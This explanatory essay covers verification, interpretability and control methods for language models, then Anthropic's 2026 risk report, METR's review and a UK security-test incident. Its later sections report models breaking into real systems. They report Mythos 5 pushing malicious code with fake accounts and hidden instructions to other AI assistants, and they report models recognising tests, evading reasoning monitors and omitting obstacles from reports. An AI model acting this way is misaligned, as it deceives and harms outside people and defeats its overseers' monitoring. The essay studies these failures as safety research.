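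The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights. The benchmark meant to test verifiers on transformers, the type of network behind language models, used two with only 68,000 to 76,000 weights and two or three layers. Its designers had also replaced one standard operation with an easier one. Another benchmark had networks of up to 68 million weights and included image generators built from transformers, but only five input numbers could vary. The only benchmark that dealt with sentences used networks of about 4,000 weights. A separate language model first turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covered a box around the lists for known paraphrases. The proof does not show that a new paraphrase would fall inside the box.

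Other researchers are attempting larger networks. Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, which works towards verifying large GPT models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about single inputs to small neighbourhoods of inputs, for transformers up to about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It relies on the way transformers repeatedly rescale the $d$ numbers they hold for each token (a word or piece of a word) to a fixed overall size. This caps each number at $\sqrt{d-1}$ times its typical size, however deep the network. In the smallest GPT-2, $d$ is 768, so the cap is about 28 times the typical size. The bounds therefore stop growing, but they may already be too loose to use by then.

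Even exact weights don't fully determine the output. Verifiers are usually designed for exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the competition's organisers had to fix the software version and processor type to judge borderline counterexamples. Verifiers also have bugs, and the organisers marked 94 of one tool's answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

*BEAVER* (2025) runs the network instead of bounding its layers. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. BEAVER explores the tree of possible answers to a prompt and adds up the probability of those it has classified as acceptable or harmful. If it has found 90% of the probability in acceptable answers and 2% in harmful ones, the chance of harm must be between 2% and 10%. The bounds are valid whenever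 the user stops the search, and the paper proves that no other order of exploration reaches a given tolerance in fewer runs of the network.

Long answers are much harder to check. If a model has two equally likely choices at each token, every 100-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. No computer could examine enough of them one by one, so the method needs a rule that can classify an answer from its first few words. Someone has to write that rule, and the result covers only the prompts the user checks.

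These methods make full use of exact knowledge of the network, but they need a formal definition of harm before they can prove anything about it. It is easy to formally define "the label stays the same", but not "the answer doesn't help anyone build a weapon".

### Proofs from a reverse-engineered mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply the missing middle level by working out what algorithm the weights carry out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), researchers turned such an explanation into a proof. They trained 151 small, single-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

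The mechanism was simple. Attention weights determine how much each token contributes to a transformer's output. In these networks, raising a number by 1 multiplied its attention weight by about 3.4, and the network copied whichever token received the most attention. With 60 and 59 in the list, for example, 60 received about 3.4 times as much attention as 59.

Running the network on all $64^4$ inputs (about 17 million) gives a proof that doesn't need this explanation. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, most of which used the explanation to reduce computation. The table shows some of them, with results averaged over the 151 networks.

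| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding two effects | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify two parts, with the crudest error bounds | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof uses the fact that if one of these networks gets certain simpler lists right, each with at most three different numbers, it must also get the full list right. This proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third proof avoids checking every combination of three numbers by assuming the worst about the details it skips.

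The researchers could prove more when they understood the network better. They could not shorten the part of the proof about copying because they knew that the network copied numbers but not how its matrices did it. Some proofs treated attention as depending only on a number's size, and their bounds were tighter for networks in which this was closer to true.

Errors with no known pattern caused the most trouble. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, and one simple component of the product is about 620 times as large as the next. Simplifying the product after multiplying therefore introduces little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix first and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large, which made the proof worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors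 don't build up in practice.

*BlockCert* (2025) faces the same problem in real language models. It replaces a transformer's blocks with simpler versions and measures the error $\varepsilon_i$ of each on a set of prompts. If block $j$ can enlarge a difference in its input by a factor of at most $L_j$, the total error is at most

$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} L_j$$

With 22 blocks and an error of 0.01 in each, this is 0.22 if every $L_j$ is 1, but about 42,000 if every $L_j$ is 2. BlockCert assumes the limits on $L_j$, because nobody can yet prove them for all the blocks of a real transformer. It explicitly claims no guarantee that holds for every possible input.

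Still, control engineers can only sample the behaviour of an aircraft, whereas Gross and colleagues could compare their explanation with every weight in the toy network and calculate how much the explanation's omissions loosened the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a general test of explanations, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. For this task, the explanation meets all three requirements for a usable theory. But "output the largest number" is an unusually easy specification, and the networks used only attention and had no ordinary neurons.

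### What a neuron's meaning can support

Researchers are still identifying the parts of large language models. A neuron is one of the many simple units between attention steps, and its activation is the strength of its response to the text so far. For years, most researchers thought that neurons mixed unrelated concepts, so they trained additional networks to separate the concepts and studied those networks instead. Their analysis of one learned model therefore relied on another.

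Several groups have returned to studying individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as one popular kind of additional network does. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reported preliminary audits of a model with 32 billion weights. The audits suggested that, when positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as "one thing".

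*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually stores a fact across many neurons, so making it get the fact wrong usually requires changing many of them.

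Such findings could supply the vocabulary for a theory, as "lift" and "drag" do for flight. A guarantee would also need rules for how thousands of neurons combine, and a limit on how often the descriptions are wrong. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that a judge model given a neuron's description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text. If some behaviour depended on 20 neurons and the errors were independent, all 20 predictions would be right only about 36% of the time.

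The descriptions work best where activations are strong. In that range, a simulation based on the description undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92% of activations in part of the model, which increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. This supports their view that strong activations matter most to the model's predictions. The result is less reassuring for safety, because a rare but dangerous behaviour could depend on weak activations and hardly affect the average error. One neuron they studied responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

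The findings might also differ in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed, and so the number an auditor would have to follow, rose about twentyfold.

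A plausible description can also be false. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several standard methods produce convincing explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which a brain scanner seemed to detect social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, as in ordinary statistics. Tigges and colleagues did include a comparison with random directions in the network, and Shone and Dunlap tested their explanations by switching neurons off.

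Neurons are already useful for narrower purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than keyword searches but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. When they were used to test "unlearning" methods, most of the methods seemed to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. An inspector can use such evidence to find faults, but finding none does not prove that the model has none.

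### Curves fitted to training runs

Some properties of a language model are predictable without any knowledge of its mechanism. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted the results with a formula, known as a scaling law:

$$L = 1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data, and $L$ is the loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. For 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 2.04 with 7 billion weights and 1.94 with 70 billion.

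Such curves can hold far beyond the data they were fitted to. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But the formula is fitted to data rather than derived from known laws, and its error is less certain than it looks. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI re-examined Hoffmann's fit and calculated that uncertainty ranges as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs.

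The larger problem is that loss says little about conduct. Suppose two models behave identically except on one prompt in 10,000, where the first refuses and the second gives dangerous instructions. Suppose this adds 10 to the second model's total loss over a 500-token answer. Its average loss then rises by

$$\frac{10}{500\times10{,}000}=0.000002$$

which is a fifty-thousandth of the difference between the two predictions above. No scaling law is accurate enough to detect that. In the other direction, the 2.9% increase that Tigges and colleagues accepted is larger than it sounds. At a loss of 2 it is about 0.06, or more than half the improvement from having ten times as many weights.

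After this first stage, developers train the model further to turn it into an assistant, which can change its behavior in ways the curve doesn't cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. On a set of unrelated questions, it then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. They found this by experiment, and no formula had predicted it.

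Learning theory offers theorems where scaling laws offer fitted curves. One of the simplest says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a trained network's true error rate exceeds its error rate on $n$ independent training examples by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln H+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of different networks that training could have produced. For 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, $\ln H$ is about 78 billion. If 1.4 trillion tokens counted as independent examples, the gap would be at most 17 percentage points. But tokens in the same document depend on one another. If the data are really a billion independent documents, the limit is about 6, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

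Researchers have proved tighter bounds, including meaningful ones for heavily compressed language models. All such bounds assume that future text will come from the same source as the training text. A user who invents a new kind of prompt to get past a model's safeguards deliberately breaks that assumption.

### Text generation as a controlled system

In control terms, text generation is a feedback loop. The state is the text so far, and the model's next token becomes part of the next state. Users steer the system with their prompts. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Aman Bhargava and colleagues used this description to study which outputs a prompt can produce. They proved a limit for a single attention layer, based on the sizes of its weight matrices. For complete models of 7 to 40 billion weights, they had to search for prompts by experiment.

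*What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting* tested whether adding up to ten tokens to a Wikipedia passage could make a language model produce the actual next token. This worked more than 97% of the time. Short prompts could even make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. In control terms, these systems are highly controllable, which is normally welcome, but here it also means that an attacker can steer them.

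Yuya Miyaoka and Masaki Inoue (2024) applied a barrier condition, the rule behind many safety filters, to each new token. Let $h$ be a score that is positive for acceptable text. The filter allows only tokens that satisfy

$$h(\text{text with the new token})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(\text{text so far})$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the next score must be at least 0.4. A score that starts positive can therefore never become negative, as long as some token always qualifies. They tested the method on Llama 3, an open language model, and reported that it reduced the number of interventions needed.

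Text generation reverses the usual division between specified and learned parts. In the simulated steering experiment by Tayal and colleagues, people specified the distance to the obstacle and the filter had to learn how the vehicle moved. In text generation, the filter can compute exactly what the text will be after each permitted token, so there is no model mismatch at that step. But Miyaoka and Inoue's score came from a classifier, another neural network trained on examples. Their proof shows that the score stays positive, but the score reflects what people care about only if the classifier is accurate.

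The same is true of conditions on a model's internal activations. In 2024 Emily Cheng, Marco Baroni and Carmen Amo Alonso trained a linear classifier to recognise unwanted meanings in a vector of activations, $z$. If the classifier allows $w\cdot z\le b$ and the current activations exceed that limit, the smallest correction is

$$z' = z-\frac{w\cdot z-b}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

This puts $z'$ on the boundary of the allowed region. The guarantee holds for that region, but the classifier learned $w$ and $b$ from data. If the model can represent the same meaning in a direction the classifier never learned, the correction does nothing. The work on neurons might help by showing which directions matter. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do.

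A conversation adds a second unknown, because the user chooses the next message after seeing the last answer. Hanjiang Hu, Alexander Robey and Changliu Liu (2025) tried to protect language models from attacks spread over several messages. They learned a model of how conversations develop and a barrier function that screens each new message. An attacker can look for messages unlike any in the training data. An AI agent that runs commands adds a third unknown, how the computers it acts on will respond, and predicting this requires a world model.

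For a short stretch of text, a program can also explore the possible continuations directly. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, a standard way of verifying software and hardware, to probabilistic statements about a model's output. Here too, the dynamics are known, but it is hard to decide which states are harmful.

### Whether a usable theory is coming

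Cammarata believes that interpretability has far better prospects than most researchers thought. The main evidence is Cammarata's experience with an image network called InceptionV1. When Cammarata and others first studied it, almost no neurons in its last layer made sense to them. After engineers improved the architecture for other reasons, 99 to 100% of that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata now claims to understand most of the network, and argues that AI agents can run the experiments needed to do the same for much larger ones. Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in interpretability, expresses the same hope in *On optimism for interpretability*.

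Others doubt that readable neurons are enough. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that the field still lacks a clear account of what a circuit is, so researchers cannot yet say precisely which parts of a network belong together. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but notes that the field was originally meant, in part, to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Researchers base neuron descriptions on the texts they happened to examine, so these descriptions, like any other learned model, are less reliable outside that range.

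According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the main long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of bad behaviour. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, so the change doesn't imply that full understanding is impossible. It does suggest that the team doesn't expect a complete theory in time for the models it must assess now.

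The optimists have good evidence that the parts of a network are more readable than researchers once believed. They have much less evidence about how small errors combine across those parts, and these combined errors made the proofs by Gross and colleagues fail. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates for typical cases. Physics has a precedent for this in the gas laws, which predict pressure accurately without tracking molecules because the irregularities of individual molecules average out.

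The possible gain is large. Take the 22 blocks again, with an error of 0.01 in each and no amplification. If the errors are independent and equally likely to push either way, their typical total is

$$0.01\times\sqrt{22}\approx0.05$$

compared with 0.22 in the worst case. With amplification, the difference can be many orders of magnitude. But gas molecules don't choose their positions to defeat the gas laws, whereas an attacker can search for the one prompt on which all the errors point the same way.

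## Anthropic's 2026 risk report and METR's review

Researchers have no usable theory of how a large language model will behave, but companies still have to decide whether each model is safe enough to use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its reasoning in August in its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026). It argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of 15 July. The argument covered Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model, called only Model 2.

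Anthropic counts a model's processing as misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, though honest mistakes don't count.

### How Anthropic built the argument

Anthropic considered a model that has access to an organisation's systems and tampers with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It listed eight ways this could happen, such as sabotaging safety research, leaving a back door in code for a future model, or copying itself to outside computers. For each kind of misalignment, it then split the risk into three factors:

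$$\text{risk}=P(\text{it exists})\times(\text{harm if nothing stops it})\times(\text{share of harm that safeguards miss})$$

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this an accounting identity. It is true by definition, so everything depends on the estimates.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| Already known | It exists, but expected harm is low and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe |
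| Unknown, and present in many situations | Very unlikely to exist; safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown, and present only in certain situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence; safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe |

Anthropic thought these estimates implied a very low risk, but rated it "low" because its uncertainty had grown. It had rated the risk "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

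Most of the estimates also depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model with such capabilities could deliberately undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic treats the lack of evidence for severe misalignment as a sign that its models are not severely misaligned, which is reasonable only if a misaligned model would have left evidence. It acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false.

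### Known structure and measured behaviour

| Support | What Anthropic relies on | Source of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | Models do badly in tests of hidden reasoning and disguised actions | Measured behaviour |
| Behavioural tests | Alignment assessments found no severe misalignment across many situations | Measured behaviour |
| Training | Similar methods produced earlier models without severe misalignment, and deliberately misaligned models were easy to spot | A specified process with measured effects |
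| Interpretability | Readings of internal activity help to check whether a model privately suspects a test | Exact weights, with meanings estimated from data |
| Monitoring and access limits | Restricted environments, protection of the weights, code review and checks of activity logs | Specified software rules, with measured detection rates |

None of these supports contains anything like an equation of motion for the model. Some of the report's disclosures also weaken the training evidence. Mowshowitz lists several, including a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour and considerable grading pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, and both the tests and the monitors rely on that reasoning.

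The best-specified parts are the rules around the model that determine which computers it can reach. These rules are ordinary software that engineers can inspect, but they can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

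The monitoring argument also assumes something about how a model would misbehave. Anthropic reasons that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, that many of these would happen where the company is monitoring, and that it would notice at least one. With invented numbers, if each attempt has an even chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one attempt out of ten is

$$1-0.5^{10}\approx 99.9\%$$

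This argument requires the detections to be independent. If the monitor misses one attempt because of the model's justification, it will probably miss the next nine for the same reason. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), cites one of Anthropic's own incidents, in which Mythos 5 wrote an invalid justification for what it was doing. Anthropic judged that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged the model because of that justification. The argument is also much weaker for harm that takes only one attempt.

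### What METR concluded

METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of rogue AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On 20 October, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's August argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

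The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

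These judgements are compatible. A smoke alarm that might not work is poor evidence that a house is safe, but someone can still believe the house is safe because nothing in it can burn.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. It had announced closer access for outside evaluators, but this came too late for the review.

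METR has reached similar verdicts before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low, partly because of its limited capabilities. In May 2026, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about a different danger, AI that automates AI research, but found the evidence inadequate. METR had much fuller access to company data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this danger.

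### The attack during a British security test

Thirteen days after the date Anthropic's assessment covers, staff at AISI noticed unusual data leaving their research systems. In a security exercise, they had been asking AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs.

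In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether that belief explained the attack. On long tasks, an agent periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue, with another program generating fake internet responses so that nobody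 could be harmed.

The added information changed Mythos 5's answers much more than its actions. After about four edits, it usually answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But with all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added an explicit prohibition, in a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

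Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. A developer who tests a model by asking what it would do could therefore get reassuring answers from a model that behaves badly in the middle of a long task.

The mistakes in Mythos 5's reasoning also favoured carrying on. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, though they concede that they have only indirect evidence about its cause in training.

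### When the model recognises the test

Language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A wing, by contrast, bends by the same amount in a test rig as in flight under the same load. Some physical products do behave differently under test, but only because someone designed them to. Volkswagen, for example, designed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when their software detected an official test.

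Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises like the one in July. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target, and the share in which it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (%) | Stated that results were fabricated (%) |
|---|---|---|
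| Mythos 5 | 60 | Under 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | 89 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Under 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 24 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Under 10 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Under 10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Under 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Under 10 |

Suspicion can bias the results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects no harm, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. A model that thinks someone is testing its alignment may hold back and look safer than it is. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it identified the exercise as one 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The newer Anthropic models, which almost never attacked, raised the possibility far more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether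 better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model recognises a fraction $r$ of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other $n(1-r)$ tests provide any information, so after a clean record the 3/n rule becomes

$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

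If a model completes 3,000 tests without a failure and recognises none of them as tests ($r=0$), its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If it recognises 90% of them, that limit rises to 1 in 100.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that when reviewers with interpretability tools examined Claude Mythos 5.2 during Anthropic's own audits, awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. In the formula above, discarding 43% of the tests would raise the limit by a factor of only about 1.75. But this assumes that the reviewers detected every case, and that the tests the model failed to recognise were as demanding as the rest. The most alarming scenarios may well be the easiest to recognise. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says very little about how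 the awareness changed behaviour, so readers cannot tell which way to adjust the results.

OpenAI has a similar problem. In November 2026, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, it also showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model is better than its predecessor at recognizing evaluations and evading monitors, the same test score is weaker evidence of alignment.

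### Limited capability as a margin

METR agrees with Anthropic mainly because it judges the models' capabilities to be limited. By this argument, even misaligned models are safe as long as they lack the skill that a catastrophe would require. The argument resembles a robust controller's margin and doesn't depend on knowing the models' goals, which is an advantage when nobody can specify or measure those goals reliably.

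The AISI study shows that such a margin can protect people but can also disappear. According to their reasoning, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete some attacks mainly because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account. The rate of attempted deliveries rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for the more capable Mythos 5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, although GPT-6 Astra's suspicion that the results were fake makes its figure hard to interpret.

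METR measures capability with a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reports that the horizon on its mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025 on the tasks METR then used. If a catastrophe requires a horizon $m$ times longer than today's, the margin lasts

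$$3.6\times\log_2 m\ \text{months}$$

At this rate, a fourfold margin would last about seven months and a tenfold one about a year. The horizon would have grown by about 85% between the date Anthropic's assessment covers and METR's review of it.

The formula is only a rough guide because nobody knows $m$. Covert sabotage differs from the tasks that METR measures, and the result depends heavily on the choice of task. In a progress report from June, METR (2026) says that agents can already recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take people weeks.

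Sabotage may also require much more reliability than a 50% success rate. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of work, a 27-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to only about 23 minutes at 99%:

$$27\times\frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.39\ \text{hours}$$

This supports Anthropic's view that current models would struggle to carry out a long secret plan. Anthropic (2025) made the same point about Opus 4, but added that limited capability gives less assurance against harm from a single action. And 23 minutes would become almost four hours in a year at METR's growth rate.

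Unlike an aircraft designer's margin, the safety margin for AI shrinks as the system gets better, and the same progress makes the margin harder to measure. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. More capable models may also be better at recognising tests and hiding their reasoning, which would weaken the evidence for the claim about covert capabilities. An argument based on capability therefore has to be renewed often, and this is likely to get harder each time.

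### What broad testing can support

Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that nobody has a specified model to offer instead. If companies rejected all evidence from tests, they would have no way to tell a dangerous model from a fairly safe one. In the AISI exercises, for example, 60% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in an attempted attack, compared with 1% for Opus 5. The models' awareness of being tested may explain some of that difference, but a company choosing between the two would be foolish to ignore the results.

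A bad result is also harder to dismiss than a clean one, because an attack at least shows that the model can attack and will sometimes try to. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's output describes its surroundings as simulated.

Searching more transcripts also helps. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it left out a batch containing a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

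That is useful evidence about the past, but the search was checked against only four known incidents. If the search detects each incident with probability $s$, it finds all four with probability $s^4$, which is 5% when $s$ is about 0.47. At the usual 95% confidence level, then, the search might still miss around half of such incidents. Anthropic also designed the search after learning what the four looked like.

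Another strength of the report is that it states its assumptions, so critics can challenge them individually. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with many of the claims, praises Anthropic for disclosing much that it could have withheld. He objects, among other things, to the list of eight pathways. He argues that Anthropic prepared for those eight, so its good performance on them is weak evidence about dangers it did not anticipate. He compares this with testing a learned model on its own training data. The pathways also omit harm that a model causes incidentally while pursuing some other goal. He thinks recent failures at OpenAI have shown that this danger is serious.

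The AISI incident is closer to the held-out test that Mowshowitz wants, because outsiders ran the exercise and Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published its report. An attack on an outside software project is not one of the eight pathways. This one caused no harm, so it does not contradict a low rating for catastrophic risk. But it showed that a model covered by that rating would deceive real people to complete a routine exercise. Together with the other eight unsanctioned runs, it accounted for about a fifth of the model's runs.
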